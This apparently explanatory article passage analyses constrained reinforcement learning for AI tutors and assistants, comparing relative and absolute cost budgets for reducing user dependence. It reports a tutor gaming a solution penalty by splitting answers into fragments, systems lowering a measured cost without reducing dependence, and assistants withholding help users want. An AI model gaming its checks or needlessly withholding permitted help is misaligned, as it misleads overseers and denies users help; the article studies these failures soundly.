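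In the smallest simulation, the policy chooses between two actions. The first earns a reward of 1, teaches nothing and has a cost of 1. The second earns 0.6, teaches the concept and has no cost. A policy trained without constraints almost always chose the first, while one trained with MC-CPO almost always chose the second. Blocking the first action only after training left an average reward of 0.0005, because the policy had never learned to choose the second. With 25 concepts, MC-CPO met all three budgets in eight of ten training runs.

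Olukola and Rahimi also built test environments from the records of 72,758 students on Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning platform, and from XES3G5M, a dataset covering 14,453 students on a Chinese mathematics platform.

| | Junyi, no constraints | Junyi, MC-CPO | XES3G5M, no constraints | XES3G5M, MC-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement reward | 30.21 | 29.27 | 34.64 | 32.26 |
| Cost: too little progress | 0.674 | 0.707 | 0.917 | 0.877 |
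| Cost: too little demand | 12.38 | 12.38 | 19.02 | 9.69 |
| Cost: engagement without learning | 23.92 | 22.28 | 27.14 | 22.56 |
| Mastery gain per episode | 0.729 | 0.862 | 0.796 | 1.226 |

Mastery gains rose by 18.3% on Junyi and 54.0% on XES3G5M, while engagement fell by about 3% and 7%, respectively. The costs improved less consistently. On Junyi, the cost for too little progress rose slightly and the cost for too little demand didn't change. MC-CPO met all three budgets in none of the ten training runs on Junyi and in two of ten on XES3G5M.

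### What the student records can't show

Olukola and Rahimi used the student records to build the prerequisite graphs and estimate mastery, then ran the policies in a simulated environment. MC-CPO never taught these students, so the gains of 18.3% and 54.0% are predictions about simulated learners. Records of past lessons can't show how a student would have responded to a lesson the platform never gave, or whether a bored student would have quit. The researchers also didn't test whether the extra mastery would last once the tutor was removed.

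The XES3G5M results may depend little on the XES3G5M data. The unconstrained policy's reward and all three of its costs match those from an earlier, purely simulated experiment with 15 concepts, to every digit reported for both. This match makes the XES3G5M results weak evidence that the method works on real students.

The records offer some evidence that engagement doesn't always bring learning. On Junyi, 26.5% of the interactions analysed were correct answers that brought no upgrade in the platform's mastery rating. On XES3G5M the figure was 3.1%. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the difference to the students, but they also measured mastery differently, using the platform's upgrades on Junyi and an estimate based on correct answers on XES3G5M. A correct answer that brings no upgrade also isn't necessarily wasted, because a student may need several to earn an upgrade.

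### Budgets that reward a bad start

Olukola and Rahimi set each budget as a fraction $\kappa$ of the cost that an unconstrained policy incurs:

$$d = \kappa \times J_c(\text{unconstrained policy}).$$

With $\kappa$ at 0.90, the budget for engagement without learning was about 21.5 on Junyi and 24.4 on XES3G5M. The XES3G5M budget was larger because the unconstrained policy was worse on that dataset. A policy with a cost of 24 would therefore pass on XES3G5M but fail on Junyi. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that meeting this kind of budget shows only that a policy is safer than its starting point.

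Olukola and Rahimi also counted a budget as met if the cost was no more than 10% above it. Since 1.1 × 0.90 is 0.99, a policy could pass by cutting the cost by 1% instead of 10%. In the simulated setting, $\kappa$ was 1.02, which the unconstrained policy would already satisfy, so improvements there may come mostly from the prerequisite rule. They didn't test that rule without the costs, so we can't tell how much the budgets contributed.

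*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, a 2026 paper on language models, sets a threshold in a similar way. The trained model must close 70% of the gap in helpfulness score between the starting model and one that always picks the highest-scoring reply. If the best score is 1, a model that starts at 0.2 has to reach 0.76, and one that starts at 0.6 has to reach 0.88.

An absolute budget sets the same limit for every assistant. Suppose that, without a constraint, assistant A would lower its users' unassisted test scores by 0.30 over a year and assistant B by 0.06.

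| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without constraints | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Relative budget (90% of that loss) | 0.27 | 0.054 |
| Absolute budget | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cut needed under the relative budget | 10% | 10% |
| Cut needed under the absolute budget | 83% | 17% |

Under the relative budget, A can pass with a loss of 0.27 while an unchanged B fails with a loss of 0.06. A developer could get a larger allowance by starting from a more harmful model.

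Relative budgets are practical because they adjust to the scale of each cost, and a modest percentage cut is usually achievable. An absolute budget of 0.05 needs a justification, perhaps based on what a role requires, and it may be too strict for any useful assistant to meet. For tutoring, Olukola and Rahimi suggest requiring measurable progress in a minimum share of teaching periods. Developers could use a relative budget to track improvement during training and an absolute one to decide whether to release the system.

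### How a budget becomes a price

Solvers turn a budget into a penalty with the multiplier $\lambda$. If $J$ is the system's total reward, $J_c$ its total cost and $d$ the budget, the quantity that the system maximises is

$$J - \lambda(J_c - d) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\right] + \lambda d.$$

The final term doesn't depend on what the system does. In effect, each interaction earns its reward $r_t$ minus a charge of $\lambda c_t$, so $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the price changes according to

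$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta (J_c - d)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Huang and Vishnoi's penalty on delegation is a price that someone chooses in advance, whereas here the budget determines it.

Suppose a coding assistant can respond to each request in three ways, and its budget is an average cost of 0.2 per request.

| Reply | Usefulness | Cost | Score at price 0 | Score at price 9 | Score at price 25 |
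|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the function | 10 | 0.50 | 10 | 5.5 | −2.5 |
| Explain how to write it | 8 | 0.20 | 8 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Give a hint | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 4.55 | 3.75 |

At first the weight on the dependence cost is zero, and the assistant writes every function and exceeds the budget by 0.3. If $\beta$ is 10, the weight rises by 3 each round. Writing the function still scores highest at weights of 3 and 6, but explaining scores highest at 9. The average cost then equals the budget of 0.2, so the weight stops rising. A budget of 0.1 would raise the weight to around 20, where the assistant would alternate between explanations and hints.

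A high multiplier doesn't guarantee a lower cost. On Junyi, the multiplier for too little cognitive demand reached about 6.1, but that cost didn't change. Some training methods also cap the multiplier, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does when it applies constrained training to language models. With a cap of 5, the coding assistant would write every function and stay over budget indefinitely.

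### Language models trained against reliance

Safe RLHF, described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), already applies the same approach to language models. It trains one model to predict helpfulness from people's preferences and another to predict harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a threshold. Replacing harm with dependence would be harder, because raters can recognise a dangerous instruction in a reply but can't see a skill that fades months later. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning costs from examples of good and bad behaviour, but its experiments tested navigation in a text game and included no cost for dependence.

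At least one 2026 experiment did train a language model with an explicit dependency penalty. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* scores supportive replies with the formula

$$U = \text{autonomy} - \text{dependency} - 1.25 \times \text{coercion} + 0.35 \times \text{supportiveness}.$$

Four small models rate each quality from 1 to 5. Manir and Oates used these scores to form pairs of better and worse replies, and trained a small language model to prefer the better ones. Its dependency score was only slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning (2.299 versus 2.327), while its coercion score was 1.931 versus 2.053.

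The overall score rose by 0.18, with about 0.15 from less coercion and only 0.03 from less dependency. A single sum with fixed weights allows training to improve whatever is easiest to change. A separate budget for dependency would have shown that dependency had hardly changed. The dialogues were synthetic, and the models whose scores guided the training also scored the results.

OpenAI has trained its models on guidelines for conversations that show signs of emotional reliance. In 2025, the company estimated that an update reduced replies that broke these guidelines by about 80% in real use, but it didn't report whether users became less dependent. *GPT-5.6* (2026) improves OpenAI's test of compliance by using simulated conversations that develop in response to the model and grading every reply. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 96.1% of replies on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the previous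 model, which OpenAI considers comparable.

No published work appears to have trained a language model with a cost based on how well real users later managed without the AI. The nearest attempt, *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), trains an AI tutor with a simulated student, which is also a language model. The tutor earns a reward when the student gets better at solving a new problem similar to the one they discussed. During the test, the student can see its own earlier messages but not the tutor's, so it can't just copy the tutor's answer.

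Even this reward didn't stop the tutor from giving away solutions. Macina and colleagues also penalised any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or made a factual error. A small version of the tutor gave away the solution in 31% of conversations with these penalties and 61% without them. The student's improvement was almost the same, at 0.25 with the penalties and 0.23 without. Because the simulated student did about as well either way, the reward alone didn't discourage giving away solutions. A human student might improve less when given the solution, but the tutor couldn't learn that from training with this simulated student.

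Training also made the tutor focus more on the short term. In a separate test, the largest trained model asked for justifications more than twice as often as before training, but never assigned independent work. Good tutors gradually withdraw support so that students can manage alone, but the benefits appear over several problems, and each training conversation covered only one. A reward for unassisted performance can therefore still favor short-term gains if the test comes too soon.

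### What a badly chosen cost can do

The coding assistant settled on explanations because its cost function assumed a dependence cost of 0.5 every time it wrote a function for the user. For a contractor who will never use the library again, the true cost may be zero. With that cost weighted at 9, the assistant would still explain instead of writing the function, giving the contractor a less useful answer without preventing any harmful dependence. Under an even tighter budget, it would give only hints.

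Some systems already withhold answers that people want. PC Gamer's *OpenAI now says ChatGPT 'shouldn't give you an answer' when asked* reports OpenAI's decision that ChatGPT shouldn't directly answer questions such as whether to break up with a boyfriend. This may help someone who would otherwise let the chatbot decide, but it could frustrate someone who has already talked to three friends and wants one more opinion.

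Lecturing is another risk. OpenAI gives an example of a good reply to a user who likes talking to AI more than to people. The reply thanks the user, explains that the AI should add to human relationships instead of replacing them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. This could help someone who is withdrawing from their friends, but if the cost falls whenever such a reminder appears, training would reward the assistant for adding one to every friendly conversation.

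A system can also lower the measured cost without reducing dependence. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty when the emotional tone of a reply is too similar to the user's. With the suggested settings, a similarity of 0.8 would give a penalty of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05. A model could avoid the penalty by answering in a neutral tone, even if the user returned just as often. The penalty would also apply to a model that shared a user's joy at passing an exam. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, after training on new data, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance. Less flattery is probably good for users, but it doesn't show that they rely on Claude less.

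*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an AI tutor trained with a penalty for revealing solutions. Raising the penalty made the tutor reveal fewer solutions, but its students also solved fewer problems. With low penalties, some versions of the tutor used a loophole, breaking the answer into fragments such as "2+3=?" for the student to complete. A cost that counted only complete solutions would not detect these fragments.

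Dependence may also move to other assistants. If an assistant lowers its dependence cost by being curt with its heaviest users, they may switch to a more obliging rival. The first assistant's developer would then see its figures improve even if all of those users became more dependent.

### Fitting the cost to the person

The simplest way to avoid refusing wanted help is to ask users what they want. For example, asking whether they want to learn the library or just finish the task would distinguish the student from the contractor. The answer could be wrong, since a student with a deadline tonight may choose to finish the task and regret it before the exam. The assistant could ask about longer-term goals at a calmer moment and let the user set those goals aside for a particular request.

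*Designing Against Deskilling* shows that an assistant can encourage learning without refusing anything. People practising fractions got guidance by default but could ask for the full answer at any time. Feedback on their own thinking helped them in the later test and also led them to ask for fewer answers. Anderson and colleagues similarly want providers to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. Because users choose this mode, it is less paternalistic than a cost imposed on everyone, but it won't reach people who never turn it on.

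Separate budgets for learners and experts would help even if the assistant knew every user's true dependence cost. Suppose half of a coding assistant's users are learners, who lose 0.5 each time it writes a function for them, and half are experts, who lose nothing. Writing every function has an average cost of 0.25, so a shared budget of 0.25 would allow it, even though the learners would bear the entire loss. A separate budget of 0.2 for learners would make the assistant explain the code to them while still writing it for experts.

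OpenAI already applies stricter policies on emotional reliance, among other things, to users it believes are under 18. Sorting users by skill is harder than sorting them by age, because someone can be an expert in Python and a beginner in statistics. A mastery vector could record this, but Olukola and Rahimi warn that students who learn slowly would have fewer lessons to choose from for longer. An assistant that wrongly classed an expert as a beginner would likewise keep withholding help that the expert could safely use.

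To check whether the cost function is working, a developer could periodically test people without the AI, comparing 500 users with 500 people randomly assigned to work without the assistant. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.013, so a loss of 0.05 would be easy to detect. These tests can't show which replies caused the loss, but the developer needs only the average loss to adjust the size of the dependence cost. The developer could then use a proxy, such as whether a reply gives a full answer, to decide which replies to apply it to.

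The tests would also reveal a bad proxy. If the penalty kept rising and the assistant gave fewer full answers, but people's unassisted scores didn't recover, full answers would probably not be the main cause of the loss. Raising the penalty further would only make the assistant less useful. The developer would need to find a better proxy or check whether the loss came from something the assistant's replies can't change, such as an employer that leaves no time for practice.
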